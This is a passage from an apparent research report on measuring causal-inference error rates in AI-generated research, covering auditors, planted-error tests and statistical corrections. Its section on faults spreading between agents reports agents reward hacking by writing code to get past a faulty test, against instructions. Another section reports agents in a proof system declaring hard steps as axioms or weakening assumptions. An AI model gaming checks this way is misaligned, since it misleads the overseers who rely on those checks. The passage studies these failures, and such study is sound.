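The E-value also accounts only for confounding. Among the hospital inpatients, 14% of people with disease A also had B, compared with 53% of those without A. The formula requires ratios below 1 to be inverted, which gives a risk ratio of 3.7 and an E-value of 6.8. That value suggests a very robust result, but the hospital's admissions created the entire association.

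### How many planted errors reviewers find

To measure an auditor's sensitivity, researchers plant known errors in a paper and count how many the auditor finds. Human reviewers do badly on such tests. *Keep calm and carry on* describes one in which more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* received papers with nine major planted errors each. On average they found about three, or slightly fewer, depending on the paper. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 test in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that only one of 79 human reviews at a machine-learning conference identified an inserted flaw. These are general tests of peer review, so their results aren't detection rates for confounding or colliders.

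One small test of AI auditors does target causal assumptions. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built ARGUS, a system that checks difference-in-differences studies for 11 possible weaknesses. One of these is a second policy that starts at about the same time and confounds the estimated effect of the first. To test it, the researchers wrote a short, sound study of an environmental policy and then planted one flaw at a time.

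ARGUS, running on GPT-4o, found 8 of the 11 flaws (73%) and did not flag the same points in the sound version. A keyword-search program found 2. Because the test included only 11 flaws, ARGUS's true detection rate could plausibly be between 43% and 90%.

In all three misses, the researchers had deleted the evidence for an assumption, and ARGUS abstained because it searched for a relevant passage and found none. When the same model reread the entire study for each of the 11 points, it found every flaw. Searching for relevant passages saves an auditor from reading the whole study, but when a study omits a confounder, there is no passage for the search to find.

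Results on real papers were less encouraging. ARGUS abstained on about 40% of its checks of 26 economics papers. On five papers that two people had also assessed, it completed 33 checks and rated the risk higher than the human assessors did in 25 of them. Zhang and colleagues think ARGUS was too severe, which seems likely, though the human ratings could also be too lenient.

A detection rate measured on planted errors probably overstates how many errors an audit would catch in real research. In an early version of the ARGUS test, the detector caught every planted error because the planted sentences contained the phrases it searched for. Planted flaws may also be cruder than natural ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports that models detected severe flaws planted in 100 good research proposals but were too lenient about subtler, natural flaws.

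*Tampered ML*, the set of machine-learning experiment designs with flawed copies, has far more cases. In 20.5% of its 1,858 pairs, the planted flaw is a confounded comparison, meaning the altered design changes something else along with the method under test. Models saw both designs and had to pick the sounder one, getting credit only if they chose correctly in both orders of presentation. Guessing would score 25%. Across all flaw types, Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9% and the older Opus 4.6 scored 43%.

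These scores look worse than they should because the researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy, and because their human reviewers judged only about 86% of the remaining pairs valid. But an auditor of a finished study has no sound version to compare it with, which makes the task harder. Models often preferred the flawed design because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. One model favoured a design with an information leak because the leak was "explicitly disclosed". In an audit, the same bias would favour an agent that writes fluent methods sections.

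There appears to be no published test in which anyone planted collider errors in finished studies and counted how many an auditor found.

### What ScientistCrew's auditors caught

Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested auditors that check a paper's wording and references. Their system, *ScientistCrew*, is a team of 30 AI agents that turns finished experiments into a paper. Before the writing starts, one agent compiles a ledger of the claims that the data support. Later, one auditor compares each claim in the paper with this ledger, and another compares each citation with the abstract of the cited work.

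In November 2026 the researchers planted 11 errors in a finished paper. They redirected five citations to the wrong papers and stretched six claims beyond their evidence, for example by extending a result from one dataset to two. They then ran the auditors three times. Separately, two people checked five finished papers by hand, two written by ScientistCrew and three by a single AI agent.

| | Planted errors found, in each of three runs | Errors people found in ScientistCrew's papers | Errors people found in the single agent's papers |
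|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 5 of 5 | 0 of 25 sentences | 1 of 57 sentences |
| Claims | 6 of 6 | 3 of 86 sentences | 2 of 93 sentences |
| Numbers | None planted | 0 of 260 | 1 of 358 |
| References | None planted | 0 of 32 | 0 of 46 |

The auditors also flagged two claims that the researchers had not changed, but no unchanged citations. Catching all six errors is limited evidence of a high detection rate, because an auditor that catches only 60% of such errors would catch all six about one time in twenty. The three runs add little to that evidence because they used the same six errors.

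The five sentences that people objected to were all too broad. For example, one paper drew a conclusion about "linear classifiers" from experiments with only one. ScientistCrew's auditor had passed such sentences because each matched a supported entry in the ledger, even though the wording was broader than the entry. The researchers then added a list of what each study had not tested. With that list, the auditor caught four of the five sentences, up from three, and flagged 21 of the 173 sentences that people had accepted, down from 24. The researchers made this change after seeing the errors, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers.

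None of the planted errors was a confounder or a collider. The closest item, found in the check by hand, was a paper's claim that one component had produced an improvement, although the experiment had changed several at once. The two people disagreed about whether this was an error, and the researchers left it out of the count.

A causal audit could easily repeat the mistake made with the ledger. If the auditor compares the agent's controls with the agent's own graph, the two will match, and the comparison won't reveal a confounder that the graph omits.

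### AI systems as ROBINS-I reviewers

ROBINS-I consists of written questions, so a language model can try to answer them. Wang, Murad and Rajjo (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT each assess 171 studies twice, using only studies to which two human teams had given the same domain ratings. Depending on the domain, Claude repeated its own rating in 79.5% to 98.0% of studies but matched the human rating in only 14.4% to 68.5%. For overall risk of bias, Gemini matched the human rating in 40.0% of studies and GPT in 23.0%. For selection bias, GPT matched it in 14.3%.

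*Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar difficulties with a different checklist. GPT-5-mini rated 128 observational studies after people had picked out the relevant passages. It matched the final human rating 64.5% of the time, while individual human reviewers did so 87.5% to 91.4% of the time. The model did worst on selection bias. Like ARGUS, it tended to rate studies more harshly than people did.

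Some of these errors are easy to prevent. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested GPT 5.1 on a related tool for randomised trials. The model's answers to individual questions broke the tool's rules 1.7% of the time, but its judgements for whole domains conflicted with the tool's logic in 39.0% of cases. ROBINS-I Version 2 includes explicit algorithms for turning answers into domain judgements, so an ordinary program can do that step and the model only has to answer the questions. This won't help if the model answers wrongly, for example by failing to identify a scan as a consequence of the outcome.

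### A pipeline that challenges its own design

Auditors can also work alongside the agent during a project. In ARA, a system that Girshovitz's team tested in July 2026, one agent proposes a study protocol and another criticizes it until no objections remain. ARA then simulates data with a planted effect, along with up to three versions that violate an assumption, and revises the analysis code for up to 12 rounds. The researchers ran it on 33 questions from CausalReasoningBenchmark, the test built on published studies, asking each question once in full and once in a vague form without the helpful details. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a single script with no checks.

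| | Full question, Claude alone | Full question, ARA | Vague question, Claude alone | Vague question, ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence interval | 7 of 33 | 11 of 33 | 5 of 33 | 13 of 33 |
| Interval on the wrong side of zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average cost per question | $0.15 | $12.83 | $0.14 | $11.94 |

The checks did not consistently bring the estimates closer to the published ones. On the full questions, ARA's average error was 30%, compared with 39% for Claude alone, but on the vague questions Claude alone came closer. The number of estimates with the wrong sign differed by only one case, which is too small a difference to favor either.

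ARA and Claude alone failed in different ways. Claude alone usually returned an estimate with no warning, while ARA more often reported that a diagnostic test had failed, that the data lacked a necessary variable such as an instrument, or that the result was only an association. Some of ARA's missing intervals came from these objections, and others came from code that didn't run. Girshovitz and colleagues argue that a benchmark should treat the two cases differently, which seems right, since a system should decline to estimate an unidentifiable effect. But they don't count the warnings or report how many were justified, and they note that experts would have to review them, so it's unclear whether ARA was detecting real problems or was just more cautious about everything.

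### What a machine-checked proof can settle

CausalSmith, originally called CausalForge, is a set of AI agents that propose new theorems about causal inference and prove them in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. This checking removes doubt about whether the proofs are valid. CausalSmith's library holds 8,179 checked definitions and theorems, including the backdoor adjustment formula. Of 144 recorded attempts at new results, 14 succeeded, 59 were sound but not new enough, and 71 failed.

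A checked proof can still prove the wrong statement. In one run, an agent declared the difficult steps as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. In another, a model changed an assumption, so the code proved less than the paper claimed. The system now scans for unproved steps and has other models compare each formal statement with its English version. Tan and Syrgkanis haven't estimated how often that comparison goes wrong.

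Proofs could help with one of the most common errors on the simulated exams, where agents used a subsidy for irrigation to claim an average effect over all farmers. Proving that claim in Lean requires an added assumption, such as that irrigation has the same effect on every farm, and readers could then see the assumption in the theorem. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) already uses the library this way. It includes about 900 lines of Lean showing that its method can recover the effect of intervening on a variable, provided that the variable and the response have no hidden common cause.

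A proof can't establish whether that condition holds in the world. The rows of the drug table could stand for either age or clinic attendance, and each reading has its own causal graph. The two graphs lead to correct theorems with opposite conclusions, and Lean would accept both proofs. To learn which theorem applies, someone has to find out how the hospital decided who got the drug.

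## How to estimate the error rate across a body of AI research

An audit ends with a verdict on one project. To turn many verdicts into an error rate, researchers have to decide what to count and what to divide it by, then correct for the auditor's own mistakes.

### Choosing what to count

Suppose an agent carries out 100 projects and runs 20 analyses in each. Of the 2,000 analyses, 300 leave a back-door path open. Forty of the projects each produce a paper with five causal claims, and 20 of these 200 claims, in 12 different papers, rest on a confounded analysis. The errors affect 15% of analyses, 10% of claims and 30% of papers.

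Claims are probably the most useful unit to count, since they are what readers act on. Counting analyses gives the most weight to whichever agent tried the most analyses, and agents can produce them quickly and cheaply, as Miao and colleagues found. Counting papers makes long papers look worse than short ones.

The total also has to come from a defined population. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about self-driving cars, whose crash counts mean little without the miles driven. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists three things that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together: how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. If agents write twice as many papers next year with the same error rate, the number of flawed papers will double. OpenAI's success estimates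 have a defined population, the tasks that its own researchers delegated, but the same figures may not hold for agents that analyse health surveys.

The rate depends just as heavily on how serious an error has to be before it counts. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, in 2,500 randomly chosen machine-learning papers. It flagged something in 99.2% of them, but a potentially substantive mistake in only 24% to 36%, depending on the venue. (The checker had instructions to ignore experimental design, so these figures say little about confounding.)

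For a causal claim, an auditor can often judge how serious an error is by correcting it and rerunning the analysis. Adjusting for age turns the drug's 20-point gain into a 10-point loss, which reverses the conclusion. Correcting the sleeping-pill study lowers the extra fractures from 2 per 100 users to 1 per 100, so the pill still looks harmful, but only half as much. Researchers need to set a rule for cases like the second before they see any results, for instance that an error changes the conclusion if it reverses the sign or accounts for at least half the effect. They also need a third verdict, "can't tell", for confounders that nobody recorded.

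### Why a benchmark score is not an error rate

Benchmark designers choose questions that contain traps, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) converts test scores to a rate in real use by multiplying each failure rate by how often that kind of case occurs. Suppose an agent conditions on the collider in 30% of test questions that contain one. If 10% of real projects contain such a collider, this mistake affects 3% of projects, and if 60% do, it affects 18%. Nobody appears to have measured how often the cases that invite causal errors occur in real research.

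There is good evidence from a related problem that representative cases work better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compared two ways of forecasting how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave. One used difficult prompts, which had made earlier models misbehave. The other took a uniform sample of past conversations and had the new model write the next reply. Among the kinds of misbehaviour that had both forecasts and whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, forecasts from the uniform sample got the direction of change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from the difficult prompts.

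The uniform sample was less reliable on exact rates. One behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast, mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the real product closely enough. A uniform sample of one million conversations will also usually miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, so deliberate traps are still better for finding very rare failures.

### Correcting for the auditor's mistakes

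Let r be the true share of flawed papers. The auditor flags some of the flawed papers and, by mistake, some of the sound ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r).

Collecting the terms that contain r gives

flagged share = r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for r gives

r = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

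Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If an auditor with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 150 of 1,000 papers, the formula gives an error rate of (0.15 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or about 7%, which is 71 papers. The auditor caught 57 of these and also flagged 93 of the 929 sound papers, so only 38% of the flagged papers are flawed.

The uncorrected flagged share can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to AI judges and shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. For the auditor above, the flagged share is too high when the true rate is below 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 33%, and too low when it is above that.

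The answer is sensitive to small errors in the auditor's assumed accuracy. Each row below starts from the same flagged share of 15%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Implied true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 13.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −8.3% |

The rate in the last row is negative, which is impossible. Barring chance variation, an auditor with that accuracy would have flagged more than 15% of these papers. Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most of the papers are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

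In a medical example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected women in a separate study.

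The same thing would happen in an audit of AI research. If n is the number of papers audited, and the researchers tested the auditor on m papers known to be flawed and k known to be sound, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/k] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where f is the flagged share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. With 500 audited papers and 50 test papers of each kind, the estimate of 7% has a margin of about 12 points either way. Auditing a million papers would only reduce the margin to 11 points. Testing the auditor on 400 sound papers instead of 50 would reduce it to 6.

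Some auditors are too inaccurate for any correction to help. The corrected estimate becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). That quantity was 0.07 for the AI auditor in Luo's test that looked for result selection using only the papers, so correction would multiply any error in the flagged share by 14. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), one model found "clear errors" in almost every article it read, and the choice of model affected the count much more than the choice of journal. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which an AI judge did not flag any, which left nothing to correct.

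Sensitivity also has to refer to the same unit as the flagged share. An auditor who catches 60% of individual errors, independently of one another, will flag 94% of papers that contain three errors. Using 0.6 in a formula about papers would therefore overstate the number of flawed papers.

### Confounding and collider errors need separate corrections

An auditor may find missing confounders easily but overlook colliders, or the reverse. In this hypothetical example, specificity is 95% for both types of error.

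| Type of error | Papers flagged | Sensitivity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding | 14% | 90% | 10.6% |
| Collider | 8% | 30% | 12.0% |

Confounding appears nearly twice as common as collider errors from the flags alone, but collider errors are slightly more common after the correction. Using the average sensitivity of 60% for both would widen the apparent gap, giving 16.4% for confounding and 5.5% for colliders.

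Comparisons between AI and human papers have a similar weakness. Suppose 10% of the papers in each group are flawed, and the auditor catches 80% of the flawed papers in both. Suppose it also wrongly flags 10% of the sound human papers but only 5% of the sound AI papers, perhaps because AI papers have smoother methods sections. The auditor will then flag 17% of human papers and 12.5% of AI papers. Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity within each group unless there is reason to think they are equal.

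### Which projects the auditor gets to see

Finished papers are a selected sample of the agents' work, so their error rate can differ from the rate across all projects. Suppose agents start 1,000 projects, 200 of which have a causal flaw. Half of the flawed projects and 20% of the sound ones produce a striking result, and only striking results become papers. An auditor who checks all the papers would find 100 flawed and 160 sound, and would correctly conclude that 38% of papers are flawed, even though only 20% of projects were.

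Selection can also make agents look better than they are. In the test described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), The AI Scientist generated ideas, experiments and write-ups, and its developers narrowed these down to three papers for human review. An audit of those three would reveal little about the work they did not select.

Looking for papers that disclose AI use is worse still. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found disclosures in only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, although about 70% of the journals they studied had AI policies. In early 2025 there were roughly 40 papers with signs of AI writing for each one that disclosed it. Authors who disclose may also be more careful in general:

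disclosure ← care → fewer errors.

Disclosure has since become more common in some places. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025, and most came from one publisher that asks authors for a separate declaration. In computer science, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that 64% of submissions to the ICLR conference and 40% of papers at the EMNLP conference included a disclosure. But 95 of the ICLR submissions contained the same statement, so a disclosure may reveal little about what the AI did.

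### When copies of one model make the same mistake

Five hundred papers by ten models contain less information than 500 papers by unrelated authors if each model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to texts by the same writer:

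design effect = 1 + (B − 1) × ρ.

B is the number of papers per model, and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between models. With 50 papers per model and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 500 papers give about as much information as 85 independent ones. If 20% are flawed, the margin of error grows from 3.5 percentage points to 8.5.

Sampling more papers from the same models adds little information. With 500 papers each, the ten models would supply the equivalent of 98 independent papers, and no number of papers could raise that above 100. Fifty models with ten papers each would supply the equivalent of 263. These figures apply if the ten models represent a wider class, such as research agents in general. If the question concerns only those ten, the differences between them are part of what is being measured, and sampling each in proportion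 to its output avoids this loss of information.

No one seems to have measured ρ for causal errors, so it is unclear whether 0.1 is realistic. With an average error rate of 20%, a ρ of 0.1 would mean, for example, that half the models err in 7% of papers and the other half in 33%. If the two halves erred in 15% and 25% of papers instead, ρ would be about 0.016, and the 500 papers would give as precise an estimate as about 280 independent papers.

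Evidence from simpler tasks is mixed on how far model errors are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models, so auditing the output of several developers may add less independent information than it seems to. But Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable pattern linking a model's errors on different questions when the model drew each answer independently. A pattern appeared when the questions shared a random seed or the same examples in the prompt. Agents that work from one template might therefore share more errors than they would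 from using the same model alone, so auditors should record the template as well as the model.

The same caution applies to AI auditors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model carried only as much information as one or two independent ratings. Kim and colleagues also found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

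### Faults that spread between agents

Agents can also pick up faults from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could act honestly by failing that test or reporting it, or cheat by writing code to get past it, which the instructions forbade.

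When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated and 2% of the others did. This comparison is weaker evidence of contagion, because nobody assigned cheating neighbours at random and some problems may simply invite more cheating:

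neighbour cheats ← problem → agent cheats.

The experiments that changed only the shared record don't have this weakness.

Deliberate cheating on code is different from overlooking a confounder, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and no agent cheated on the second problem in the networks. The results still show that agents' faults need not be independent, even when each agent rarely misbehaves alone. If research agents read one another's analyses, an audit should treat the whole team as one cluster. Otherwise, the audit might count one bad control copied into 20 projects as 20 separate pieces of evidence about how often agents choose bad controls.

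### A study that could measure the rate

Researchers could measure the rate now, but they would need the cooperation of an organisation that runs many agents, since only the organisation has the job records. The population might be every project with a causal question that its agents started in one quarter, including crashed or abandoned projects. The researchers would draw 400 at random from the records, spread over as many models, templates and teams as possible.

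Some of the 400 sampled projects will have missing logs or no clear verdict, and dropping them would reintroduce selection bias. According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in one of OpenAI's reports leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Auditors can instead report bounds, as *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends for unreported incidents. If 36 of 360 auditable projects are flawed and 40 can't be audited, the rate in the whole sample lies between 9% (36 ÷ 400, if none of the 40 are flawed) and 19% (76 ÷ 400, if all of them are).

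For a human comparison, the researchers would give a sample of the same questions and data to human teams. Comparing the agents with whatever human papers exist would be cheaper, but people may delegate the easy questions and keep the hard ones:

AI does the work ← difficulty → error.

Auditors should not know who did the work. For a blinded comparison in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), the researchers removed the templates, fonts and layouts from human papers before experts rated them alongside AI papers. However, they had favoured highly cited human papers, so the groups weren't matched. Blinding seems feasible for text. In one test covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. Logs would be harder to disguise, so auditors could record a first verdict from the paper and code, then open the logs and record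 a second.

An AI auditor could screen all 400 projects, and experts could then read every flagged project and a random sample of the rest. Vaid's blind readers (themselves language models) checked 10% of the unflagged work, which is probably too little here. With a true error rate of 7% and the auditor from the earlier example, about 6 flawed projects would be among the 340 unflagged ones. If experts read 34 of the 340, each flaw they found would count as ten and raise the estimated rate by 2.5 percentage points. Reading 170 would reduce that to half a point.

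Experts miss errors too, so the researchers would plant confounding, collider and selection errors in some sound projects to measure the sensitivity of both the AI and the experts. Bianchi and colleagues did this on a small scale. They planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and their checker found 60% of the mistakes. The planted errors should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and all seven that no AI system found were deletions. Together the systems caught 93 errors, while the best one caught 71, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which pooling can increase. If five auditors each pass 90% of sound papers and make mistakes independently, all five would pass only 59% of those papers.

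Even a study of this size would be imprecise. With 400 AI projects, 400 human ones and only the AI auditor's flags, it would detect a difference between error rates of 10% and 20% about 70% of the time, and would usually miss a difference of 5 percentage points. Clustering would reduce its precision further. To calculate intervals, the researchers could adapt a method from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which repeatedly resampled whole papers and redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity each time. They would resample whole models or teams instead of papers.

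The published results should give a corrected rate and interval for each type of error. They should also list separately the errors that changed a conclusion, those that changed only the size of an effect, and those whose consequences nobody could determine. A project that leaves out a confounder and also drops cases according to a collider would count under both types but only once in the overall rate.
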